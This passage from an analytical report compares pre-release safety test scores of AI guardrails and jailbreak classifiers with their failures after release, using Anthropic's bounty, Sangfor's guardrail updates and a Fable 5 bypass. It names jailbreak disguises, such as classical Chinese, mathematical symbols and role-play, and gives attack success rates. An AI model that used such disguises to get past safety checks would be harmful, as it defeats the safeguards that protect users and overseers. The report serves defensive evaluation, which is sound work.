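Discovery times are even harder to compare. Four attacks got the previous generation to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. The only attack to do this to the exchange system took 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours to find on average, and the single one in the production system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues note that the production system's minimum time of 30 hours is the longest of any system. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if all the systems are equally hard to break. These figures also leave out the hours of everyone who failed. Counting those, attackers found one vulnerability in the production system in about 1,736 hours of work.

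The bounty also missed serious weaknesses. In 569,000 queries, its participants found no attack that made the two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Refusal rates changed much less between testing and release. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and those systems then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. The second detector in the two-stage system also had a 0.1% target, and that system refused 0.036%. The test therefore overstated refusals by at most a factor of three. The true false positive rates are lower still, because some of the refused requests were presumably attacks. The split into drift and response would predict this result, since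 people with harmless questions have little reason to change them because of a detector. The production system's 0.050% comes from a month in December 2025 when it flagged requests without blocking them.

### Six threats that got past Sangfor's guardrail

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a commercial guardrail through two months of use. Sangfor deployed the first version on 30 March 2026. When its security team confirmed a new kind of failure in customers' traffic, a set of AI agents generated about 4,000 training examples of it, selected the useful ones and retrained the guardrail, which took 16 to 24 hours. Three of the six failures in the study are ways of disguising a request, and the other three are subjects that the guardrail hadn't trained on.

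Ming and colleagues built the test sets from real traffic and excluded the examples that had seeded the training data. These are the F1 scores, as percentages:

| Threat, in order of appearance | First version | Version in use at the time | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
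| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The first version averaged 85.3 on six public safety benchmarks but 58.3 on these threats. After six updates, its average on the threats had risen to 97.9, while its benchmark average had risen only to 86.8. A developer who tracked only the benchmarks would have missed both the failures and the fixes.

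The scores in the first column are low partly because Ming and colleagues chose threats that the guardrail handled badly. The middle column is more informative because it works like a leave-one-family-out test in chronological order. Each version had trained on the earlier threats but not on the next one. Training on earlier threats raised the score on the next one by only 3 to 11 points, and training on that threat itself raised it by another 11 to 74, so the guardrail still needed examples of each new threat.

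F1 also combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score. On gambling, the first version caught only 42.6% of harmful requests. On role-play, it caught 97.4% of harmful requests but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After the updates, it caught at least 97.7% of harmful requests in both categories and flagged at most 1.7% of harmless ones.

These failures were probably mostly due to drift. Other researchers had already published attacks of all three disguised kinds, and the gambling requests were found through customers such as banks. Some users may have been trying to bypass Sangfor's product specifically, but they can't be distinguished in the study from people who would have sent the same text to any chatbot.

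Sangfor counts 14 of 15 threats in the two months as closed. The exception, an attack in a language with little training data, went to the security team after two failed rounds. "Closed" means that the new version passed a test, normally an F1 of at least 95 with no large loss on earlier threats. The test doesn't measure whether, or by how much, the share of successful attacks among customers fell.

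Deepfake detectors also did worse on material from real use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) collected fakes that circulated on social media in 2024 or that users sent to a detection service. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks, which left typical detectors close to chance. Most of the people who made these fakes had no reason to know about those detectors, so new generating tools and a wider range of sources and languages probably explain the drop better than deliberate evasion does.

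### A bypass within three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with detectors meant to block dangerous help with hacking. By 12 June, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported getting past them. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because several weaker models could do the same.

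Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 that grades a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0. One that got a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw, would have scored high in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but would score 0 today.

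Counting only severe bypasses after release is a sensible way to decide which to fix first, but it makes the record hard to compare with an earlier test score, because tests usually count every forbidden answer. The defence will appear to do better in use than in the test, even if the detector misses the same share of requests.

Outsiders and the developer can also disagree about whether a bypass happened. SecurityWeek reported on a public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general public information. A more systematic outside check, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted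 most attacks, but more got through than the aggregate figures suggested.

Some pre-release scores are for a different kind of attack. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's report on Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injections in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement, but the Amazon researchers used a jailbreak, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts it.

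### Whether the ranking survives

A buyer who only has to choose between defences needs the scores to rank them correctly, even if the exact values are off. Ming and colleagues also tested eight open guard models on Sangfor's six threats, so we can compare each model's average F1 on the public benchmarks with its average on text that had caused trouble in real use.

| Guard model | Six public benchmarks | Sangfor's six threats |
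|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.4 | 72.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 86.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 83.2 | 57.4 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 73.2 | 46.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.2 | 32.0 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 37.9 | 16.5 |

Scores were 16 to 38 points lower on the threats than on the benchmarks, but the order barely changed (rank correlation 0.93). The same model came first on both, and the same three came last. The benchmarks were less useful for choosing among the good models. YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B came second on the benchmarks but scored almost the same on the threats as the two smaller Qwen models. Much of the overall agreement comes from the LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma models, which Ming and colleagues say handle mixed Chinese and English text poorly.

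The averages also hide large differences between threats. For misinformation that could cause injury, the rank correlation with the benchmarks was only 0.43, and LlamaGuard came second. No model scored above 27.1 on misinformation about territory, so a buyer worried about that threat would have had no good choice.

These results concern drift, because the senders weren't responding to any of the eight models. Results are more mixed when attackers do respond. Static scores ranked Nasr and colleagues' seven defences in roughly the same order as an adaptive search did. But in *EXE-Bench*, scores over time ranked the malware detectors NGramConv and BBDnn in the reverse of their order under deliberate attacks.

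Results from Anthropic's detectors are weak evidence both for and against held-out scores predicting what happens after release. Cunningham and colleagues tested several designs on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attackers, none of whom had exchanges in the training data. The combination of a probe and a small detector did best, and the production system built on it then had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities under open attack. They chose the weights of the combination on the same test data, but equal weights did nearly as well. In the earlier study, an improved version of the detectors stopped more of the stored attacks than the prototype did, but the public broke the updated system, while the prototype was not broken. The stored attacks had been aimed at the prototype, so the comparison favoured the improved version. In both cases, the later counts are so small that luck could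 explain the order.

Large differences are more likely than small ones to persist when the test changes. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of three models as web-browsing agents, gives attack success rates without extra safeguards of 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 55.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.7% for Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rates were 7.4%, 4.1% and zero. The order was the same in both cases, and also when the models controlled a computer. But if all three figures with safeguards come from 148 cases, as the 0.7% does, the gap between Opus and Sonnet is 11 successes against 6, which could easily be chance. Mythos Preview's lead over both is too large to be easily explained by chance. All these tests took place before the models' wider use, so they show only that the order stayed the same when the test conditions changed.

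A ranking that was correct before release may also fail afterwards, because attackers concentrate on the detector in use. Suppose the email company chooses detector A because it misses 6% of injections and detector B misses 8%. Attackers then spend six months on A and none on B. A's miss rate rises to 40%, while B might still miss about 11% of the same mail. This doesn't prove that B was the better choice, because attackers would have worked on B if the company had installed it. The fair comparison is between A after attacks on A and B after attacks on B, but the company can observe only one of these in use. It can approximate both before release by giving the same attackers the same budget against each detector.

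### Failures that nobody records

A missed attack usually triggers no alert, so a record of failures after release contains only those that someone noticed by other means. To find them, Sangfor relies on customers, its own security team, published research and a program that looks for unusual traffic. The program compares each conversation with the nearest training examples and sends a group of unusual conversations to the security team only if the group contains at least 30. A rare attack, or one that resembles familiar text, may never reach the team. In the same study, Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard, which trains on prompts it classifies as unusual, never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation because they looked like ordinary text.

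Reviewing a random sample of the mail that the detector let through helps only if attacks are fairly common. If the email company checks 3,000 of these messages and finds no injections, up to 0.1% of all the mail let through could still be injections, or about 1,000 in a million. Comparing two independent sources of reports works better. If employees report 30 missed injections, investigators find 20, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6, or 100. The two lists contain 44 different injections, so about 56 remain unknown. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to notice the same obvious cases.

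Companies also decide which records to publish. Anthropic's account of its challenge includes the successful attacks, and Sangfor released its test sets, but only the companies have the logs needed to count successful attacks in ordinary use. Companies whose products did badly have less reason to write a paper, so published cases may make held-out scores look more reliable than they are. A dramatic public bypass can have the opposite effect, because it attracts attention that blocked attempts don't.

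Attackers' effort also varies, and dividing by the number of queries corrects for this only if the rate of discovery is constant. It wasn't constant in Anthropic's challenge, where all four complete successes came in the last two of seven days. If each had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of this would have been about 0.7%. Participants had to work through the levels in order, they learned as they went, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. If the challenge had ended after five days, it would have recorded no complete successes. The same problem affects the comparison of Anthropic's four systems, because the production system received less than a third as many queries as the previous generation.

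Finally, most companies repair a defence while they are still recording its failures. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming. It also changed its biology classifier after launch to flag fewer harmless requests. A year of incidents for "Fable 5" would therefore describe several defences with different thresholds. The 99% figure is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle the next technique, just as Sangfor's scores after each update were weak evidence of how its detector would handle the next threat. To make such a record usable, the company should log the version and threshold in use at each failure, keep a copy of the released version, and replay later attacks against it. Without that copy, a month with few failures could mean that the original detector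 was good, that the latest repair worked or that the attackers had moved to another product.
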